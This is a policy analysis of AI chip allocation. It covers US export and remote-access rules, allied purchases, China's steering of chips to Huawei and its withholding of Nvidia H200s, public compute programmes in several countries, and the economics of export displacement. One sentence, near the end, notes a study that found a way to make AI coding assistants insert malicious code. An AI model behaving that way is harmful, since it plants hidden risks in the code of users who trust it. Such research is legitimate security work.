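The exemption would be less valuable in late 2026 than when senators first proposed it. Companies already need no licence to export to most allied countries, and eight large American firms have licence-free access to the UAE. The exemption would help most in countries such as Saudi Arabia, where exports still need individual approval. The bill would also require officials to consider securely extending the exemption to some allied countries. A Japanese or German cloud company could then compete on more equal terms with Microsoft for customers in the Gulf.

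### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Renting creates its own security problem, because a Chinese company can use chips in another country without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the main American attempt to address this. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and also covers data centres in allied countries. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the bureau, unusually, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

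A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed state. Dividing that threshold by the TPP of each chip gives its size:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

A data centre in Osaka with 10,000 B200s could therefore rent 300 of them to Chinese companies without a licence, but not 400. An operator can't avoid the limit simply by dividing the work between sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources and work as one system, according to Morrison Foerster. The limit is harder to enforce across separate operators. A Chinese company that rented 300 processors from each of ten unconnected providers would have 3,000, though training one large model across them would be difficult.

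The rule continues to apply after the sale. If the Osaka data centre starts with Japanese customers and later exceeds the threshold with Chinese ones, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centres already over the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, to get one. Those that miss the deadline may face restrictions on future supplies. Officials will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

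The rule also favours American-headquartered buyers by exempting them from its new licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, provided the supplier meets the reporting requirements. If a Malaysian cloud company and an American competitor ordered the same processors for neighbouring sites in Johor, only the Malaysian company would have to wait for a licence, even if it had no Chinese customers.

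Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. Singapore is on the list of five even though it belongs to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Diversion there is a reasonable concern because it is a major trading centre. Still, its government might well doubt the value of political alignment if its companies can lose licence-free access at short notice.

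If data centres turn away Chinese customers, some of their capacity will become available to others, and some chips they would have bought may go to American or allied buyers. Nobody can yet say how many, because the grace period has not ended and officials may grant licences.

### How allies have responded

European governments have sought both an understanding with Washington and computing power of their own. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, or about a million chips at $40,000 each. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, and the United States promised to try to facilitate exports once these were in place. This arrangement resembles the Gulf agreements but is much looser, because it reserves no quantity of chips for Europe and European companies decide most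 of the purchases.

Several companies have bought chips for data centres under domestic control. The French AI company Mistral planned a site near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and Deutsche Telekom planned one in Munich with 10,000. Japan has subsidised purchases by domestic cloud companies such as Sakura Internet. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to South Korea's government and to Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. That is more than seven times what the United States authorised for G42 a few weeks later.

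South Korea did not need an export licence for these chips, but it still had to bargain with Washington. That same week, the two countries settled the terms of a trade deal in which South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Japan had promised $550 billion. If Washington had then demanded matching investment for chips as well, both countries could fairly have objected that they had already promised to invest.

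Domestic ownership lets an ally decide who uses the chips first, and a foreign cloud company can't withdraw them, but American law still applies. Mistral could not sell its processors to a Chinese-owned company in France without an American licence, and the new remote-access rule limits whom it can rent them to. An ally must also buy the next generation of chips from Nvidia or another American designer.

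Fudan University argues that the March draft would have left Europe and South-East Asia with data centres on their own soil that were in practice American "enclaves". Officials might have inspected servers and operating records, and applicants might have had to reveal their customers and business plans. A Chinese university has an obvious interest in this criticism, and some of it rests on guesses about how officials would have applied the draft. But an allied company would have good reason to worry about revealing commercial secrets to a government that also promotes its American competitors.

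The university gives the example of Nscale, a British company that agreed to provide Microsoft with the computing power of 200,000 GB300s. Nscale planned to install about half of them in Texas and the rest in Norway, Portugal and Britain. The European share is European-owned, but Microsoft gets to use it. Allies that want computing power for their own companies and public services need to reserve it in their contracts, regardless of who owns the data center.

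### Influence, money and the risk of overuse

Supporters of these bargains think the United States should use its control of scarce chips while it lasts. A partner that builds its AI industry on Nvidia's hardware and software will find it expensive to switch to Huawei. The United States can also insist on common standards for security and customer screening, which no company could impose on a foreign government. And American companies earn money from the sales.

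The UAE is the best evidence for this view because it removed Chinese equipment and accepted American monitoring. Its help against Iran is weaker evidence because the UAE had its own reasons to oppose Iran, which is just across the Gulf, and might have helped without any chips. Washington keeps its influence after the first delivery, since the UAE will want newer processors every few years and G42's approval expires in April 2027.

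Bargaining over chips can undermine the controls that give governments their leverage. Officials justify licence requirements on security grounds, which becomes less credible when they use those requirements to win investment. If a data centre is too risky to receive 200,000 chips, an investment in Texas does not make it safer. If it is safe, an ally can reasonably ask why it should have to invest. Conditions such as inspections and customer checks avoid this problem because, unlike matching investment, they reduce the risk that justified the control.

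Frequent bargaining could also drive allies away, as critics warned when the United States announced national ceilings. Few can leave for now because China is itself short of advanced chips, but the danger is greater over a decade, especially if Washington keeps changing its terms. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that the Gulf deals would survive a change of chief executive at Nvidia because they rest on agreements between governments. A new US president may pose a greater risk to them.

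Moving capacity abroad can also leave domestic users with less, depending on what is scarce at home. If an American cloud company has chips but no electricity for them in Virginia, putting them in Abu Dhabi doesn't delay any American data centre, and its American customers may be able to use them from there. If it has power ready in Texas, each processor it sends to the Gulf is one it could have used at home. The 5-gigawatt campus would also put a great deal of American-designed hardware within range of Iranian missiles, a risk that American ownership of the chips does not reduce. That is a reason to limit how much critical work depends on the campus.

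## How China directs scarce chips to its own firms

China cannot negotiate for the newest American chips as the UAE did, and its own factories make far fewer advanced chips than its companies want. Since 2025 its government has reportedly steered domestic output towards Huawei, barred foreign processors from state-funded data centres, and held back H200s that the United States was willing to sell. Beijing has published very little about these measures. Most reports rely on unnamed sources, and government documents or company financial accounts support only some of the claims.

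### What Chinese factories can make

The CNAS estimate of Chinese production in 2026, equivalent to 390,000 H200s, is the average of two outside forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected China to make 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D. CNAS converted both into H200s by TPP, and its result implies that one 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H200:

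| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Equivalent in H200s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 300,000 | 230,000 |
| Bloomberg | 700,000 | 550,000 |
| CNAS average | | 390,000 |

The average is equivalent to about 170,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A single data centre can use more than 400,000 processors of that generation, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

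The lower estimate assumes that high-bandwidth memory limits chip production and that Huawei gets all of it. That is probably too pessimistic for China as a whole, because Huawei's rival Cambricon has also been selling more chips. But memory is clearly a serious constraint. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making it in volume in November 2026, although China's makers of ordinary memory were having a record year. Huawei ships processors with its own brand of high-bandwidth memory but has not named the manufacturer.

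Rising prices also suggest a shortage. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to unnamed sources cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%.

The other limit is advanced logic wafers. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it has to expose each layer several times on older ones, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Huawei got around this for a while by obtaining nearly three million chips from TSMC, probably using a company called Sophgo as a front, so some Chinese processors contain silicon made in Taiwan. SMIC and its competitors are expanding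 with government support, but sources in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* say even a drastic increase is unlikely to meet local demand.

### Huawei's place in the queue

In November 2025 the Chinese government was intervening in how SMIC distributed its output and trying to give Huawei priority, according to unnamed people cited in *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025). Other articles, including TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025), repeated the claim but relied on the same Wall Street Journal reporting, so they add little evidence.

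The claim is still plausible because state investors are SMIC's largest shareholders, and officials could influence its production without issuing a formal order. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, the government also reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two Chinese equipment makers at the centre of a chip initiative in March 2023. Nobody has published a quota, a list of protected orders or the share of wafers that Huawei receives.

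A Chinese chip designer that loses its place at SMIC may not know whether officials intervened or Huawei offered more money, whereas an American supplier that postpones a customer to fill a rated order is following a published regulation. In this respect the Chinese system resembles the guidance that Japan's MITI gave the country's memory makers in the 1980s.

China has a reasonable case for favouring Huawei. The company can link thousands of weaker chips into one large system, which partly makes up for their lower quality but uses a lot of electricity. If SMIC divided the same wafers among ten designers, each would have fewer chips to test its hardware and pay for its software.

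Giving Huawei priority does not necessarily prioritize AI, because SMIC also makes the processors in Huawei's phones, and Huawei can decide how to divide its wafers between phones and AI chips. Huawei's cloud division also competes with Alibaba and Tencent, so both have good reason to worry about depending on Huawei for processors. They can turn to other Chinese designers, but those designers also need wafers and memory.

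### Rules and subsidies for buyers

Chinese cities have openly favoured domestic chips for several years. In 2024 Shanghai set a target for more than half of the processors in new AI data centres to be domestic by 2025. Beijing's city government aimed to be able to build data centres entirely from domestically controlled technology by 2027, and offered support to companies that bought domestic processors. These targets and incentives still allowed the use of Nvidia's chips.

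The national rule for state-funded data centres is reportedly stricter. In November 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that regulators had told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, and that officials would decide on projects further along case by case. OODAloop's *China's AI chip pivot accelerates as US export restrictions bite* describes the ban as formal, but the government has not published a text that outsiders could check for exemptions.

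A rule like this guarantees Huawei and Cambricon some customers and gives software developers a reason to adapt. Most AI programs were written for Nvidia's chips, and running them well on Huawei's Ascend chips can mean rewriting code and dividing the work differently. A private company might put this off for years if it could still buy Nvidia's. Switching also raises electricity bills, because weaker chips use more power for the same work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that several provinces had cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic processors.

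Small companies can rarely buy a cluster of any kind, so many cities give them vouchers towards renting one. Shenzhen sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year under a policy published in December 2024. It pays up to half of the cost of renting computing power to train large models, or 60% for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan for each company. If every recipient claimed the maximum, the money would cover 50 companies a year.

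Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in July 2025. That would buy at most 2,400 of Huawei's new cards at the company's September 2026 price. Vouchers help a small company compete for existing processors but don't increase the supply. During a shortage, some of the subsidy probably goes to data-centre owners through higher rents.

### Turning away Nvidia's chips

China's government has also limited purchases of chips that its companies could legally get from the United States. It began with the H20, after Washington allowed sales again in the summer of 2025. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, and mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. News organisations then reported that officials were discouraging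 companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

The summons is on the public record, but the purchasing guidance is known only from unnamed sources. Nvidia's financial reporting supports their claims. The company sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025 and said that large orders had not come in.

When the United States eased its licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country. Companies were told not to buy it "unless necessary", and officials discussed exemptions for universities and research. In May, Nvidia said it had no revenue from H200s in China and did not know whether China would let any in.

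The government relaxed its position in July because companies were desperate for computing power. The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they needed and why. Its unnamed sources thought the total might be less than 200,000. Chinese companies had asked for more than twice as many (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). The companies could use the H200s only for training and had to run inference on Chinese chips, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026).

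This division makes sense for Beijing because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks, and Nvidia's advantage is greatest there. Inference is easier to spread over smaller groups of weaker chips. Analysts in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. The United States had cleared Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators allowed shipments to Hong Kong, which has separate customs controls but not enough electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia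 H200 shipments reach China*. Renting processors in other countries has also become harder since the American remote-access rule took effect in November.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If that is right, Beijing was keeping out more computing power than CNAS had expected Chinese factories to produce in the whole year. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would need up to about 420 megawatts, before cooling.

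The estimate of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $18 billion. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the three months to October 25. At the same price, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in another quarter, or may not have recorded the sales yet. Otherwise the estimate is too high. In November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had not included any in its forecast.

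### Why refuse chips during a shortage?

Blocking imports normally helps domestic producers because buyers switch to their products, but this works badly at first in a severe shortage. If Huawei and Cambricon can already sell every processor they make, an imported H200 takes almost no sales from them, and blocking it leaves a Chinese developer with one fewer chip. The effect is the reverse of an export with a displacement rate of zero.

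The benefit to Chinese chipmakers must therefore come later. A company that expects customers in 2028 can justify building a factory now, and its investors may be less afraid that Nvidia will return with a better product at a lower price. Developers who have rewritten their software for Ascend chips may also keep buying them. This is a common argument for protecting a young industry, but a protected company has less reason to improve. Competition between Huawei, Cambricon and smaller designers reduces that risk, unless Huawei gets most of the wafers.

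Security is a second reason, and the concern has a basis. American lawmakers have proposed tracking exported chips, and CNAS recommends that the United States require location verification for them. The US government has also banned, allowed and taxed chip sales to China within a single year. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the country's AI industry should not depend on those decisions.

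CNAS suggests a third explanation, that uncertainty about imports gave Beijing bargaining power before a summit between the US and Chinese presidents. A government that appears not to want the H200 can offer less in return for it. This may explain why officials used informal guidance, which they could change without announcing a new policy. But it also meant that companies had to plan data centres without knowing whether they could import the chips.

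### Few Huawei chips go abroad

If China wanted to use its processors mainly to gain influence abroad, it would have to take them from its own companies. The known offers have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said a project there would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the remarks within a day, and Huawei said it had not sold any there. Those 3,000 chips would have been 1% of the lower production estimate for 2026.

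That July, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend 910Bs to potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed any sales. For its better 910C, Huawei reportedly offered remote access to systems in China. Remote access would let Huawei serve foreign customers while keeping the hardware, much as American cloud companies do in the Gulf. In November 2025, the head of Huawei's South Korean business said the company would launch AI processors there in 2026, but he did not say how many.

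Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. He was defending American export controls, which gave him a reason to emphasise Huawei's weakness, but the lack of confirmed foreign deliveries fits his account.

China therefore seems to have put domestic users first, at least while output is low. It has had more success abroad with open-weight AI models than with chips. Anyone can download these models and run them on American hardware, so China can spread them without giving up any of its own chips. The priority on domestic users could change if production grows. CNAS warns that large American chip sales to China might speed up that change, because Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips at home and leave more of Huawei's for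 foreign customers.

### Gains for chipmakers and costs for developers

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Cambricon's revenue has grown very quickly since late 2024, and it has reported its first annual profit. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate chip sales for Chinese AI servers, and analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected domestic products to take 90% of the market. But market share is a poor measure of success here, because a country's own companies have 100% of the market if it imports no processors, however few they make.

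Developers began complaining about access to chips before Beijing restricted the H20. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In November 2025 Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company could not add servers as fast as customers ordered computing power. Wei and colleagues report that a shortage of chips delayed a DeepSeek model in 2025, though the claim comes from unnamed people.

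None of these executives publicly blamed the Chinese government, which would have been risky. American controls caused most of the shortage by keeping out Nvidia's best processors and the machines that SMIC needed. Beijing's contribution is easiest to see after January 2026, when the United States was prepared to license the H200. Requests for more than 400,000 H200s are better evidence of what developers wanted than their public statements.

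Prices suggest that the cost to Chinese buyers was considerable. A university procurement notice of October 21, 2026, cited in EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), lists two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000. By late October, one asking price for an eight-chip server on the mainland was roughly three times the price a year earlier. Higher memory costs account for some of the increase, but import limits must have made the chips more expensive too.

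Even at that price, the H200 may have been the better purchase. According to Huawei's published plans, its 950 series would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the H200. At 250,000 yuan, the Huawei card would cost about 31,000 yuan per 1,000 TPP, compared with 28,000 for the university's H200s. This comparison ignores memory, electricity and the cost of rewriting software, and large customers may pay less than the quoted prices. The gap would be much wider at the price Nvidia charges when import limits don't apply.

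For now, Chinese developers are probably losing more than chipmakers are gaining, because shortages of memory and wafers, rather than a lack of customers, limit the chipmakers. Beijing may still judge the loss worthwhile if it leads to a chip supply that Washington cannot cut off. It could reduce the loss quickly by letting in the H200s already in Hong Kong for training, but building a Chinese source of high-bandwidth memory will take longer.

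## Sharing out public computing power at home

Keeping chips in a country, even through a right of first refusal, does not determine who there gets to use them. Several governments have therefore started to provide computing power themselves, mainly to universities and small companies. The United States does this through its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), India through the IndiaAI Mission, the UK through its AI Research Resource (AIRR), and the European Union through its AI Factories. South Korea has bought GPUs outright for this purpose. Users get processors for a limited time, which most of the programmes measure in GPU hours (one GPU running for one hour).

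### Size and demand

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has led NAIRR as a pilot since 2024. The pilot offers time on existing university and government supercomputers, along with resources donated by companies. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists federally supported systems with 1,360 H100-class processors and about 870 older A100s, though NAIRR shares some of these machines with other programmes. Among the donors, the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 hours, according to NSF, which equals about 114 processors running for a year. Donations are less dependable than the public systems, and by September 2025 the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its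 first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre.

India's government subsidises GPUs that private cloud companies offer through a public portal. The portal had more than 38,000 on offer by early 2026, against an original target of 10,000. But in February Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use, or 38% of about 40,000. The cloud companies own the GPUs and may have had commercial customers for some of the others. By March the government had approved 190 projects, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. Spending has also been slow. The website veda.ng reports that the IndiaAI Mission had received about ₹4 billion by early February, of the ₹104 billion the cabinet had approved.

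South Korea committed 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) to buy 13,000 GPUs, which the cloud companies Naver, NHN and Kakao operate, according to the OECD. In the first allocation round, 514 applicants requested a total of 13,712 GPUs, and the science ministry gave 4,224 to 159 of the applicants, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. A second purchase, in 2026, covers another 9,704 processors of newer types. Cloud companies will use 3,328 of these, about a third, for their own commercial services, which users will buy on the ordinary market.

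Britain's main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 processors. A second system in Cambridge, Zenith, replaced the older Dawn in October 2026. Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for applications was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Start-ups alone asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, as Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports. Sovereign AI is the government fund that chooses which start-ups get time. Running without a break, Isambard-AI could supply:

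5,448 processors × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU hours a year

The start-ups' requests were therefore 40% more than the whole machine could deliver in a year. In June the government doubled their share.

The EU spreads its programme over many sites. EuroHPC JU (2026), the joint body that buys Europe's shared supercomputers, counts 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "antennas". JUPITER in Germany, one of the largest machines, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, but it is also used for ordinary scientific computing. Users apply for time on a particular system, so there is no single European queue to compare with South Korea's or Britain's.

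### How applicants get time

| Programme | Main applicants | How it chooses | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | Researchers and educators; small firms with federal grants | Peer review | Free |
| IndiaAI | Start-ups, researchers, educational institutions | Eligibility checks, plus a competition for model developers | About ₹65 an hour |
| South Korea | Companies, universities, research institutes | Review, with reserved shares | Free for academia; 5–10% of market price for industry |
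| UK AIRR | Researchers, companies, public bodies | Review and partial lottery | Free, but companies must fund part of the project |
| EU AI Factories | Researchers, companies, public authorities | First come, first served for smaller industrial requests | Free for small AI companies; other firms pay |

NAIRR awards computing power much like a research grant. Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read. A committee with a member from every provider then matches successful proposals to machines and may reduce the amount awarded. The decision can take three months, though a small trial allocation takes two weeks. Reviewers expect applicants to show how they calculated the amount they need. One request that Michael and Middelkoop recommend as a model lists 200 training runs at about 250 GPU hours each, for a total of 50,000 GPU hours.

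The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. Each applicant had to score up to five other proposals or lose their own place, and officials designed the process so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking others down. The scores sort proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets time first, and a partial lottery decides between proposals when there isn't enough time for all of them. A lottery is sensible when reviewers can't reliably tell proposals apart, and it gives little-known applicants the same chance as famous ones. For awards of up to 10,000 hours, staff do a lighter review and give priority to people who have never used the system, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, Britain's main public research funder.

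The British government can also pause any open-access project to make room for urgent national needs. This power is something like a rated order, but it applies to the government's own machine and doesn't interrupt a private company's customers.

Europe favours speed for companies with small requests, which can get entry-level access within two working days. For up to 50,000 hours over three months, EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days, in order of application. Companies submit larger requests by one of two monthly cut-off dates. A start-up can plan around these timelines much more easily than around a three-month review. But in a shortage, approving requests in order of application favours early applicants regardless of the quality of their projects.

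India and South Korea also hold competitions for companies that want to build national AI models. India received more than 500 proposals and chose 12 start-ups in the first two phases, according to its Press Information Bureau. South Korea planned to set aside about 6,000 B200s for its national models, while an ordinary project could get at most 128 B200s or 256 H200s, the Lokmat Times reported. If the five groups in the Korean project shared the chips equally, each would have 1,200, about nine times the ordinary B200 limit.

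Some programmes reserve computing power for applicants who would probably lose an open competition. One South Korean programme gives early-career researchers 30% of its resources and awards extra points to applicants outside greater Seoul, according to Digital Today. The OECD's *GPU provision measures under the National AI Project* (2026) describes another that sets aside 264 B200 GPUs for small companies and start-ups. The science ministry can take back GPUs that recipients barely use.

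Britain's start-up route is more like venture capital. Officials assess a company's strategic value, technical quality, growth prospects and need for computing power, and can award up to a million hours. In return, the state has obtained the first option to invest in several recipients, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Taxpayers could then share in a company's success, but officials may come to prefer companies that look like good investments over ones doing useful research with little prospect of profit.

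### What a low price does

India's headline price of ₹65 an hour is about a quarter of the ₹259 world price its technology minister quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. Users may see much higher prices. In March 2026, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed a machine with eight A100s at about ₹3,176 an hour, or nearly ₹400 per GPU, though this may have been the price before subsidy. At ₹65, price is unlikely to deter most users. The Takshashila Institution suspects that bureaucracy does, and start-ups need both government recognition and demonstrated AI experience to qualify.

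British companies pay nothing for computing time but must fund part of the project. When a small company is developing a product, the time can make up at most 45% of eligible costs. A company that wants £450,000 worth of time therefore needs a project with at least £1 million in eligible costs, and must find the other £550,000. This discourages frivolous requests, but it also excludes start-ups with a good idea and no investors. South Korea charges 5 to 10% of the market price, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. This charge is easier to meet and still gives companies some reason not to ask for more than they need.

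### Which foreigners can use the machines

Access to NAIRR depends more on where people work than on their nationality. Users must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, but most resources do not require citizenship. A French researcher employed in Ohio can use it but would lose access on moving back to Paris. Businesses generally qualify only if they are small and hold federal grants, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the American subsidiary of a large foreign company probably would not qualify.

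The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. A foreign company's British subsidiary could meet these requirements, though the usual definition of a small company also counts the parent's staff. Odyssey, one of the first six start-ups to get computing time, has a British research team and operations in California. The government can require the research to happen in Britain, but keeping the resulting model or profits there would be much harder.

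The EU provides most formally for partner countries. EuroHPC JU opens its call for AI in science to universities, companies and public authorities in member states and in countries associated with the EU's research programme, so a Norwegian university can compete with a Danish one on the same terms. India recognises start-ups only if they are incorporated in India, so a foreign firm would at least need an Indian company. South Korea publishes its results by sector, not nationality, but the five groups in its national model project are all Korean: LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage.

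### What users have produced

Most of the published evidence consists of success stories. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a model that identifies crop pests, software for planning cervical cancer treatment, and a study that found a way to make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. The University of Bristol describes work on dementia and on detecting illness in dairy cows. The programmes' funder or operator chose these examples, and neither account compares them with what rejected applicants achieved, so they can't show how much the results depended on public computing power.

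Counting awards can also overstate access. *After the Award* (2026) examined the public terms of 15 schemes through which academic and non-profit researchers might get AI models or computing power, and ten met its criteria. It points out that a scheme may count a credit as access even if the researcher cannot activate it or use it with the necessary data. Because it studied terms and conditions, it doesn't measure how often this happens. In Britain, *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a user survey and a simulation to study how research computing is shared out. These methods can reveal problems in the queue, but not what the research achieved.

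A British pilot could produce better evidence. The UK government planned to give about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credits (*Cloud access call*, 2026). If too many applied, officials would filter them on quality and then hold a ballot. Outside evaluators will survey both successful and unsuccessful applicants. Because a ballot makes the two groups similar on average, later differences between them would be good evidence of the credits' effects. But with only about 20 winners, the evaluators could detect only a large effect, and companies can drop out of the study. The lottery for Isambard-AI could be studied in a similar way.

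### Many small awards or a few large ones

All of these programmes are small beside a private data centre with 400,000 processors of the B200's generation. Converting the public chips into B200s by TPP gives a rough comparison:

| Public resource | Processors | Equivalent in B200s | Share of a site with 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's H100-class chips | 1,360 | 600 | 0.15% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 2,400 | 0.6% |
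| JUPITER | 24,000 | 10,500 | 2.6% |
| South Korea's first purchase | 13,000 | 13,000 at most | 3% at most |
| IndiaAI, early 2026 | 38,000 | 17,000 if all were H100s | 4% |

The gap exists within countries too. Naver alone is adding 60,000 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, more than four times as many as the South Korean government first bought.

Supporters of small awards can point to how little computing power most researchers have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Britain's 10,000-hour award equals four or five GPUs running for three months, so it would roughly double what such a researcher has during that time. That is enough to test an idea or look for flaws in an existing model. NAIRR also requires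 its research projects to share their results openly, so others can build on them.

Critics can argue that awards of this size are too small to train a leading model, and that the gap is growing. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, or growing roughly fivefold each year. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU hours to train in 2024, not counting earlier experiments. Even the British maximum for a start-up, one million hours, is little more than a third of that. If Isambard-AI's 1,000 projects had shared the machine equally, each would have had about five processors.

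In South Korea's first round, the ministry avoided spreading chips too thinly by rejecting about two-thirds of applicants instead of cutting everyone's allocation. As a result, the average award matched the average request, at 27 GPUs. But mistakes in selection matter more when awards are large. A British start-up that receives a million hours uses as much computing time as 100 projects with the 10,000-hour award.

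Large awards make the most sense for projects that need many processors at once and could not rent them commercially. A company like Naver can buy its own chips, so giving it public ones may add little to what it would have done anyway. Small awards to universities are probably a better use of limited public computing power, although they will not produce a rival to the leading private models. A government that buys new GPUs during a shortage also competes with other buyers, including companies at home, so giving universities more access may make domestic cloud companies wait longer for their own chips.

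## What has been measured about innovation and exports

Supporters of rules that give domestic buyers priority for scarce chips say that exports leave those buyers short. Opponents say that the rules weaken the chip industry by reducing its sales. The two claims can't both be fully true of the same batch of chips, because if domestic buyers would take the chips that would have been exported, the industry doesn't lose those sales.

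### The displacement calculation

Suppose a government stops a company from exporting X chips, and the displacement rate is d. Domestic users gain dX chips, and the seller loses up to (1 − d)X sales. As an illustration, take 100,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each:

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chips for domestic users | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Most sales the seller could lose | 90,000 | 10,000 |
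| Most revenue the seller could lose | $2.7 billion | $0.3 billion |

If exports are depriving American start-ups of chips, a ban should cost Nvidia little, because it could sell those chips in the United States instead. A loss of billions would therefore mean that few of the chips would have found American buyers.

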